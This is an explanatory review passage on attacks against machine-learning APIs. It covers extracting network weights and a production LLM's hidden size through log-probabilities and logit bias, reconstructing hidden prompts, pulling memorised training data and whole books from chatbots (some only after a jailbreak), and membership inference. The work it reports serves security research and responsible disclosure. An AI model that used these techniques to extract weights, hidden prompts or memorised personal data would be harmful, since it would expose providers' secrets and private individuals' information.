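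Their attack works on networks whose units compute max(0, *x*). Each unit returns zero until its input passes some point, after which its output rises in a straight line. For example, 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 4) is zero until *x* reaches 2, and then rises by 6 for every increase of 1 in *x*. An attacker who sees exact outputs can find the bend at 2 and the new slope of 6. These two values fully describe the unit, except for rescalings of its weights that don't affect the output. In a larger network, the attacker finds the bends, uses the changes in slope to work out the first layer, and then repeats this for the next.

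The attacker must also find out which side of its bend each unit is active on. In deeper networks, the 2020 attack had to search through combinations of sides, which double in number with each extra unit in a layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a method that remains practical for large layers.

When the API returns only labels, the attacker has no slopes to measure. But the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever a unit switches on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first work to use labels alone for this kind of recovery. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, it was tested only on networks with no more than four hidden units. They then developed a faster method that follows the boundary from bend to bend.

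They tested it on a network with 832 hidden units, but they computed slopes from the network's own parameters, assumed that each earlier layer was already perfectly known, and skipped a sorting step that would have taken weeks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some units are almost always active, so the attacker rarely sees them switch, and that finding a switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. They partly got round this by inferring the missing weights from the next layer.

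In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained multi-layer networks, without using information from inside the model (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The table lists the largest networks in each of these works.

| Work | What the API returned | Parameters | Hidden units | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
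| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | One exact score | 100,480 | 128 | 3 million queries, under an hour |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | All raw scores | 1.2 million | 2,048 | 30 minutes on 256 cores for the new step |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Labels | 100,000 | Up to 4 | Several hours on one core |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels, with help | 935,370 | 832 | About 25 hours on 256 cores |
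| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | About 14,000 | 64 or 96 | 5 billion to 106 billion queries |

At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries for the 2020 attack would cost about $300. The queries for the 2026 attack would cost between $500,000 and $10 million, even though the digit or clothing classifier it copies has only about a seventh as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in depth, but withholding scores clearly makes exact recovery far more expensive. The copies in the 2026 attack agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures.

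The number of scores matters as well as their precision. When a unit switches on or off, every score changes slope, and each change is another measurement of the same weights. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) combined these measurements to reduce rounding errors without more queries. The improvement was clearest with 32-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic used in most earlier work.

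Attackers also need less prior knowledge now. Earlier attacks on convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, assumed that the attacker knew how the layers were arranged. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovered the arrangement of every network tested, whether the attack used raw scores or only labels.

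None of these attacks comes close to copying a large commercial model exactly. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that they typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and its authors could not use them on larger image models that run at 16 bits. The attacks also depend on changing inputs by tiny amounts, which a chatbot user cannot do because the inputs are words.

### Distorting the scores

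A provider can also keep returning detailed scores but make them slightly wrong. Chen and colleagues describe several defences of this kind. One adds a final layer that makes the scores partly random without changing the top answer. Another chooses the distortion that would most disrupt the training of a copy. A third group distorts scores only for queries that look unlike the model's usual data, on the assumption that copiers send such queries.

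According to Chen and colleagues, most active defences distort the model's outputs at random, which makes the protected model significantly worse. Even a defence that never changes a label can harm honest customers. Suppose a model gives a payment a 93 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and the defence reports 61 per cent. The label is still "fraud", so the model's measured accuracy doesn't change, but the payment drops down the fraud team's list and perhaps nobody checks it.

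A copier can train a second model to recover the original scores from distorted ones. Chen and colleagues consider such attacks the greatest threat to their defence. A copier can also ignore the scores and use only the labels, so a defence that keeps every label correct can't protect a model better than an API that returns labels alone. For stronger protection, the provider has to return wrong labels, which harms honest customers and may still not stop a determined copier.

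A provider is better off withholding confidence scores than distorting them, unless customers need the scores. In that case, rounding is useful because everyone knows how large the error can be. A score rounded to two decimal places is off by at most 0.005, which is accurate enough for most decisions about a loan or a suspicious payment.

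## Token probabilities and the changes of 2024

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Google let developers request log-probabilities from their language models. They also offered a logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens before the model picks one. A developer could use it to stop a tutoring chatbot for children from swearing. In March 2024, two research teams showed that combining these seemingly harmless features revealed facts about commercial models that their owners kept secret.

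The 2016 attacks solved equations for all of a model's weights, which is infeasible for a language model with billions of them. But a language model's last step is a single matrix multiplication, and anyone who collects enough of its outputs can find a pattern in them.

### How the scores reveal a model's width

Before it picks a token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The developer chooses the length of this list, which is called the hidden size or width. The final layer multiplies the hidden vector **h** by a fixed matrix **W** to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

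**z** = **Wh**

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the LLaMA models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. The table shows its logits after three prompts.

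| Token | Row of **W** | Prompt A, **h** = (1, 1) | Prompt B, **h** = (2, 0) | Prompt C, **h** = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| no | (2, −1) | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| never | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| often | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In every row, the logit for C is twice the logit for A minus the logit for B, because C's hidden vector is twice A's minus B's and multiplying by **W** preserves such combinations. Any other hidden vector with two numbers is also a combination of A's and B's, so the lists of five logits will span only two dimensions, however many prompts someone tries.

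An outsider who can see the logits but not **W** or **h** can use this to find the hidden size. They collect logit vectors until each new one is a linear combination of the earlier ones, and the number they needed is the hidden size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Rounding errors prevent real logits from fitting the pattern exactly, so both teams used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the vectors vary in each independent direction. Pythia-1.4B, an open model, has a hidden size of 2,048, and the variation in its logits drops sharply after 2,047 directions. Carlini and colleagues came within one of the true hidden size for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 directions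 at its usual numerical precision.

The same calculation recovers **W**, but only up to an unknown transformation. If we double the first column of **W** in the example and halve the first number in every hidden vector, all the logits stay the same. After prompt A, "no" still gets 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 1. More generally, for any invertible square matrix **G**,

(**WG**)(**G**⁻¹**h**) = **Wh**

Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a transformer, the usual design for language models, can always be adjusted to match some other version of **W**, so nobody can tell from any number of responses which version the provider uses. Most models rescale their hidden vectors to a standard length. In principle, this narrows the possibilities for **G** to rotations and reflections, but the method for narrowing them takes too much computing for large models.

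The unknown part, **G**, is small compared with the whole layer, **W**. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 2,048, **W** contains about 205 million numbers and **G** about 4 million.

### From five probabilities to the whole vocabulary

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a user could bring any token into the top five by giving it a large enough logit bias.

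The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token in that response. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels this term. If the attacker adds a bias *B* to token *i* and compares it with an unbiased token *r*, then

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᵣ = *z*ᵢ + *B* − *z*ᵣ

Suppose a rare token appears in the list after its logit is raised by a bias of 20, and its log-probability is 8 higher than the comparison token's. Its original logit must have been 12 lower than the comparison token's. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every logit relative to the comparison token, and the low-rank argument then applies.

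The comparison token takes up one of the five places, so each query reveals four new logits. Recovering every logit for one prompt therefore takes 25,000 queries if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more tokens than the hidden size.

OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that all five sizes were correct:

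| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the final layer only for the first two models, to protect the weights of the others. They withheld the GPT-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request and deleted the data they had collected.

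This was the first precise information that anyone had extracted from inside a commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer, though the hidden size does give a rival a clue to how large the model is. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. The method depends on the last step being a plain multiplication, and earlier layers contain more complicated operations.

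In a post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team says it had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that the idea would work on commercial APIs. It notified the affected companies in December and gave them the usual 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

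### Identifying models and noticing updates

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $1,000. The variation dropped between directions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted responses would have made the size look larger. This guess is weaker than the measurement, because babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and 4,608, which is nine times 512, lies within the measured range. They also suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 are about that large, but this estimate depends on the first guess.

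Their more useful idea was to treat a model's set of possible logit vectors as its signature. In the toy example, (4, −2, 2, 0, 4) is a combination of A and B, so the toy model could have produced it. If the fourth number were 1 instead of 0, the vector would have to come from another model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-70M saved at different points in its training. An output from one version fitted only that version, not the ones saved just before or after it. The test requires a full set of scores from the model, but not the prompt that produced them.

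Customers could use such signatures to find out whether a provider had changed a model without telling them:

| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the signature | No update |
| The logits but not the signature | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the final layer alone |
| The signature, in only a few directions | A small add-on to the weights, known as a LoRA update |
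| The whole signature | Full retraining |

An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. However, the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly, so a failure to match does not prove that the company is complying with the licence.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers and that companies did not need to change their APIs. They argued that knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model, while customers had few other ways to check what they were paying for. By the time they published, OpenAI and Google had already changed their APIs.

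### Recovering hidden prompts

Token probabilities also contain information about the text that came before them. A user already knows what they typed, but many products add a hidden prompt containing the developer's instructions and sometimes private information. For example, a travel company's hidden prompt might list the hotels its chatbot should promote.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first checked how long information about an earlier word remains in a model's next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in a Wikipedia text with a synonym and compared the probabilities of later tokens. Far from the changed word, the most likely tokens had almost the same probabilities as before. But many digits in the full list still differed, so much of the information about the change was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

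They then trained a small language model on 2.33 million example instructions to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities. The target was Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The small model recovered 27 per cent of hidden prompts word for word from the basic version of Llama and 23 per cent from the chat version. The prompts were at most 64 tokens long, and results were worse on kinds of prompt unlike those in its training data. It recovered 8 per cent of a set of coding instructions exactly from the chat version.

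The researchers used 20 different phrasings to ask the chat version for its hidden prompt, but never got an exact copy. A model trained to guess the prompt from the answer's text alone also never produced an exact copy, but it scored 65 out of 100 on a measure of shared words, compared with 76 for the model that used probabilities. The probabilities therefore helped more in recovering the prompt's exact wording than its general subject, which is often clear from the answer alone.

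Morris and colleagues needed the whole list of probabilities, and used logit bias to reconstruct it when an API hid it. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and Finlayson (2025) improved the method by using the probabilities of several tokens in a row. They could compress each list without losing information because a model's scores span only as many dimensions as its hidden vector. They recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods did, and in one case the rate rose from 17 to 60 per cent.

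*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 logits of a model that answers questions about pictures can reveal, with better than chance accuracy, details that the question did not mention. If an app told outsiders whether a private photo showed a dog and also gave them those logits, they might learn something about the background too.

### What customers used the probabilities for

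Many developers want log-probabilities for the same reason lenders wanted confidence scores in 2016. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who used log-probabilities to judge the model's confidence in its classifications reported that they disappeared when the model had to answer in a fixed data format. The same models returned them with reasoning turned off and no fixed format. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asked for another way to score confidence. A reply pointed out that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered log-probabilities since the first, o1-preview.

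Researchers use log-probabilities to detect memorised training data and to show how human writing differs from a model's. Auditors use them to check whether a provider has changed a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requests a single token at regular intervals and tests whether its average log-probability has changed. The method can detect a single step of further training and costs a thousandth as much as earlier ones. Without log-probabilities, auditors have to compare text. Most users cannot see logits, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for substituted models that works without them.

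Some current models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, still return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for an older interface, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Accounts of what providers now return differ somewhat. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now give the log-probability of only the chosen token and no longer allow logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) studies what the top 20 log-probabilities reveal. Its web version, *precision extraction*, states that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic returns log-probabilities at all, and gives security as the reason. That fits OpenAI's largest models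 but not Luna.

Security may not be the only reason providers withhold log-probabilities for reasoning models. If a model has used a thousand hidden tokens to conclude that a payment is fraudulent, it will then give the word "fraud" a probability close to 1, even if its reasoning included serious doubts. Log-probabilities are probably a worse guide to a reasoning model's confidence than to another model's, so providers lose less by withholding them.

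### Checking calibration through logit bias

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 per cent of the statements it gives an 80 per cent probability should be true. Checking this normally requires access to the probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check it when the API returns only text but still accepts a logit bias.

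Suppose the model has to answer "true" or "false", and normally picks whichever has the higher logit. If the auditor subtracts 1.39 from the logit of "true", the model will pick "true" only if its original logit was at least 1.39 higher than that of "false", which corresponds to a probability of at least 80 per cent. In general, to test for a probability *t*, the auditor adds −ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)) to the logit of "true". The model's answer then shows whether the original probability of "true" was above or below *t*.

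An auditor could find each probability by repeatedly halving the range, but that takes several queries per statement. Plaud and colleagues ask about each statement only once and combine the results. For example, an auditor might divide 2,000 statements at random into two equal groups:

| Group | Threshold | Statements above it | Of those, actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 70 per cent | 400 | 300 |
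| Second 1,000 | 80 per cent | 250 | 210 |
| Difference | Between 70 and 80 per cent | 150 | 90 |

Because the groups are random, the difference between them estimates how many of 1,000 statements have probabilities between the two thresholds, and how many of those are true. About 150 statements fall in that range, but only 90 of them, or 60 per cent, are true. The model is overconfident in that range, although the auditor does not know which statements fall in it.

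Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted API. Using one query per statement, they measured calibration about as accurately as by reconstructing the probabilities with four or five queries. They also used the answers to correct the models' overconfidence or underconfidence, and got more than 98 per cent of the improvement that the real probabilities would have given.

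As the auditor adds statements, this method's estimate of calibration error improves more slowly than an estimate based on full probabilities. For *N* statements, the known upper limit on the average squared error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−2/3) with full probabilities and *N*^(−2/5) with the single answers this method uses. At those rates, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many statements with full probabilities and about 316 times as many with single answers. The method also works only for questions with two possible answers. It could replace part of what customers lost when providers withdrew log-probabilities, but only where logit bias is still available.

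### Comparing the remedies

Removing logit bias stops both 2024 attacks, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full set of probabilities without it. But customers use the setting to control what a model writes, and Plaud's method depends on it. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would block the attack and still let the children's tutor avoid swear words.

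Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias is less effective. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias required shows how far its logit was below the top one. The best version of this attack needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are available.

In 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that removing logit bias does not completely hide a model's width either. They used prompts after which the next token was almost random, and sampled until the same tokens had appeared after every prompt. This gave them a table of log-probabilities for those tokens, to which they applied the low-rank argument. On 32 open models, their estimates of the width were off by 23 per cent on average, and four were exactly right.

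For models with billions of parameters, they needed more than 200 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000, a thousand times as much as finding the size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2024. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53 per cent for models above 3 billion parameters. A rival would probably learn little from such a rough estimate.

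Google and OpenAI restricted the use of log-probabilities and logit bias together, but still let customers use each feature separately. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack was ten times cheaper with both, so the restriction would raise the estimated cost of attacking gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to about $20,000. A large company could easily afford that, but has little reason to pay to extract a layer it cannot use.

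The restriction protects hidden prompts less reliably. Once someone has recovered a model's signature, they need fewer logits to work out the rest. In the toy example, anyone who knows A and B needs only C's first two logits, 4 and −2, to calculate the other three. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, knowing the signature reduces the work for each later prompt by a factor of about 24. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could do the expensive work of recovering the signature and publish it for everyone else.

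How much noise a provider needs to add depends on what it wants to hide. Zhang and colleagues developed an attack that identifies the number format a model uses for its logits, and tiny random changes defeat it. Number formats differ in precision, and coarse ones can represent only certain values. Suppose a format allows only multiples of 0.25, and three logits are 2.25, 1 and −0.5. The API subtracts the same amount from each, say 2.613, and returns −0.363, −1.613 and −3.113. The gaps between them are still multiples of 0.25, which reveals the format.

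Real formats have uneven gaps between the values they can represent, so the attack searches for a single shift that turns all 20 log-probabilities back into representable values. For BF16, a common 16-bit format, it checks at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes milliseconds. The results suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The precision of the rest of the model remains uncertain, and Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor. Customers could use the attack to notice if a provider silently switched to a cheaper, less precise version.

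Hiding the final layer takes more noise, because the sharp drop in variation survives small errors. When Carlini and colleagues stored an open LLaMA model at 8 or 4 bits per weight, the rounding errors did not affect their attack. Larger random errors made the recovered layer less accurate, but they also make the probabilities less useful to customers. The noise must be the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, or the attacker can average it out. A provider that only wants to hide the width can add small random variation in extra directions. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768, without materially affecting its predictions.

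A provider can charge more for requests with logit bias or limit how many each customer can make for the same prompt. Few honest customers would notice, since they rarely need thousands of these requests for one prompt. But an attacker can spread the requests across many accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep a shared record of all its customers' prompts, which Carlini and colleagues warn could create a serious privacy risk. Hiding a model's width would not be worth that risk, because it matters much less than protecting what customers write in their prompts.

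## Training data in ordinary text answers

An API that returns only text, without scores or probabilities, can still leak its model's training data. A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, and it memorizes some passages well enough to reproduce them. Anyone who finds the right request can read those passages in the answer.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. With the usual research methods, only 0.02 per cent of the tokens the model produced belonged to copied passages. The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made the model drop its conversational style and write text like the web pages in its training data, which made copied text about 150 times as common.

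The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200, or about two cents each. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code and a bitcoin address. The model also gave out personal details of dozens of people. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 per cent contained real ones rather than only invented ones.

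OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers compared the outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row (roughly 37 words) were identical. They chose that length after looking for accidental overlaps between existing training datasets and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe.

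This method misses memorised text that is not in the collection. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in their collection. They estimated that someone with more money could extract about a gigabyte, but this estimate assumes that ChatGPT behaves like a much smaller open model.

The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. In the paper, they thank the company for helping to mitigate the problem but don't say what it changed. In a post about the study, *extracting training data from chatgpt*, they point out that a provider can easily block one kind of request, but the memorised text stays in the model and a different request may extract it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two attacks that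 undid a model's training as an assistant and recovered thousands of examples from its training data.

### Why models memorise some passages

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. Many models do this for about 1 per cent of their training data. An outsider rarely has the training document, so the test is meant to show the most an attacker could extract.

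The test can badly underestimate memorisation in a chatbot. Nasr and colleagues tried it on 1,000 long passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had already produced for them, and the model completed only 3.5 per cent. The closely related gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had less chatbot training, completed 75 per cent of them. OpenAI's chatbot training had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

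Larger models memorise more. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of two LLaMA models. The 7-billion-parameter model produced about 630,000 different 50-token passages that matched the web collection, while the 65-billion-parameter model produced 2.9 million.

A model is also more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in training, either because the data contains many copies of it or because the developer goes through the same data several times. Developers often train a small model for longer than would be efficient if only training mattered, because a small model is cheaper to run once customers are using it. Nasr and colleagues suspect that this longer training is one reason ChatGPT had memorised so much.

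### Extracting whole books

Books are useful for these tests because researchers can compare a model's output with the published text. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers used a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals.

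The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and came in the right order. They got these results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 per cent | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 per cent | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
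| Grok 3 | 70.3 per cent | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 per cent | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright. Most other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, though even the 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data for all four models. None of the models could continue its opening.

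Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the companies, because they used different settings for each model and mostly reported the most successful run. GPT-4.1's low figure also reflects its refusals more than how much it memorised. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text by restarting at each chapter and repeating refused requests. They also chose mainly books that an open model had memorised heavily, so an obscure novel is probably much harder to extract.

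The researchers told the companies in September 2025. Their method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Fine-tuning and a disputed measurement

Some APIs let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can undo the training that taught the model not to recite its sources. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books not used in the fine-tuning. They report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words.

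Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the percentages. The percentages include any run of five or more words that matches the book, collected from 100 attempts at every excerpt. A model can easily write "she closed the door behind her" without having memorised it from a particular novel. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording, which a capable model could use to reconstruct short phrases.

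One of the paper's experiments supports this objection. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale* but produced almost no long passages. Cooper argues that the researchers should have repeated the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would show how high the score can get without memorisation.

The paper now reports that when the models had been fine-tuned on other authors' books, 76.6 per cent of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Some books were much more exposed than this average suggests. For example, long runs from GPT-4o covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues also compared the test books with text the models had written for unrelated books, and found far fewer matches. That helps to rule out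 coincidence, but it doesn't test whether the models took phrases from the summaries, because the summaries in this comparison described different books.

The study's results on Llama-3.1-405B are more informative because Meta released the model both before and after training it as an assistant. The earlier version scored 92 per cent and produced a 2,680-word passage. Assistant training reduced the scores to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, and fine-tuning raised them to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. The exact scores have the same weakness as the others, but such a large fall and recovery suggests that assistant training mostly hides memorised text.

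Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500. The scattered fragments this produced are a poor substitute for buying a copy, because nobody could put them in order without the book. But a single fragment can do harm if it contains personal data such as someone's address.

### Membership inference with and without scores

Extraction of training data from commercial models has mostly relied on text alone. Richer fields should help more with membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, than with extraction.

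Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the standard version of this attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). A classifier might give the right diagnosis a score of 99 per cent for a patient in its training data and 85 per cent for a similar patient who was not. The attacker trains imitation models on their own records. Because they know which records each imitation was trained on, they can train another model to tell from the scores whether a record was in the training data.

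Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) that an attacker can infer whether a record was in a classifier's training data without seeing confidence scores. They made small changes to a record and measured how much it had to change before the classifier gave a different answer. Records from the training data tend to need larger changes. The attack worked about as well as those that used scores, so hiding the scores mainly forces an attacker to send more queries.

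Results on large language models are much weaker. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied one of the strongest known attacks to models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. It also required training many comparison models, which would be extremely expensive for anyone targeting a large commercial model.

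*CheckMIABench* (2026) tested attacks that need less computation on the Pythia family of open models. It compared text that a model had just trained on with text that it would have seen next. None of the attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On the smallest model, the best attack identified about 2.5 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others, but it did worse on larger models.

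Some studies report better results. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, say that earlier methods often mistake unseen text for training data. Their method adjusts the model's output probabilities to reduce these errors, and it beat earlier methods on three common benchmarks. But such benchmarks can mislead if the training texts are older than the others, because an attack may only be detecting their age. *CheckMIABench* guarded against this by confirming that methods with no access to the model could not tell its training texts from the others.

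An average near chance doesn't mean that every document is safe, since a model may have memorised a few heavily repeated ones. If a novelist suspects that a company trained on her book, a long word-for-word passage from the model is much better evidence than a membership score. But the company may still have used the book even if she can't extract such a passage.

### Counting the attempts needed

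Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, propose measuring extraction risk by how many attempts an attacker needs. They define extraction as an API outputting any text from a protected set, such as a collection of clinical notes. An API is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ attempts on average to obtain any protected passage of *l* tokens or more. If the passage that is easiest to extract has a one in 1,024 chance of appearing per attempt, *b* is 10. If *b* is 32, the attacker needs more than four billion attempts on average.

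Those four billion attempts are for one chosen passage. An attacker who would accept any of *M* passages may need fewer, because *b* can fall by as much as log₂ *M*. With about a million protected passages, a *b* of 32 for each one guarantees a *b* of only 12 against this attacker, or about 4,000 attempts.

To estimate *b*, the researchers assume a very capable attacker who can control how randomly the model picks its tokens. If the model ranks the right next token *r*th by probability, the best settings give that token a chance of at most 1/*r*. If a passage has three tokens ranked first, second and fourth, the chance of getting all three is at most 1 × ½ × ¼, or one in eight, so *b* is 3.

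The API in this study shows the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position. The estimate uses 1/*r* for tokens in this list, where *r* is the token's rank, and the model's ordinary probability for the rest. If the fourth-ranked token has a probability of 2 per cent, showing the list raises its estimated chance to 25 per cent. The estimate exaggerates the effect of showing probabilities because it assumes an attacker who already knows which token is right and can choose new settings for each one. The researchers accept this because they want an upper limit on the risk.

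The researchers tested open models rather than live services. For many ten-token passages of web text, a general language model that had seen only the preceding words would need about 1,000 attempts to reproduce the passage. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needed about one. After the researchers trained GPT-2 on company e-mails, they could extract two kinds of text from it especially easily: repetitive text, such as form letters, and very distinctive text, which has few plausible continuations once the model has seen the beginning.

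The study's main argument is that differential privacy is an incomplete measure of extraction risk. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the chance of an output, but extraction depends on how high that chance is to begin with. Suppose a model trained without the record would produce a passage with probability *p*₀. If δ is zero, the probability after training with the record is at most

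e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/*p*₀)

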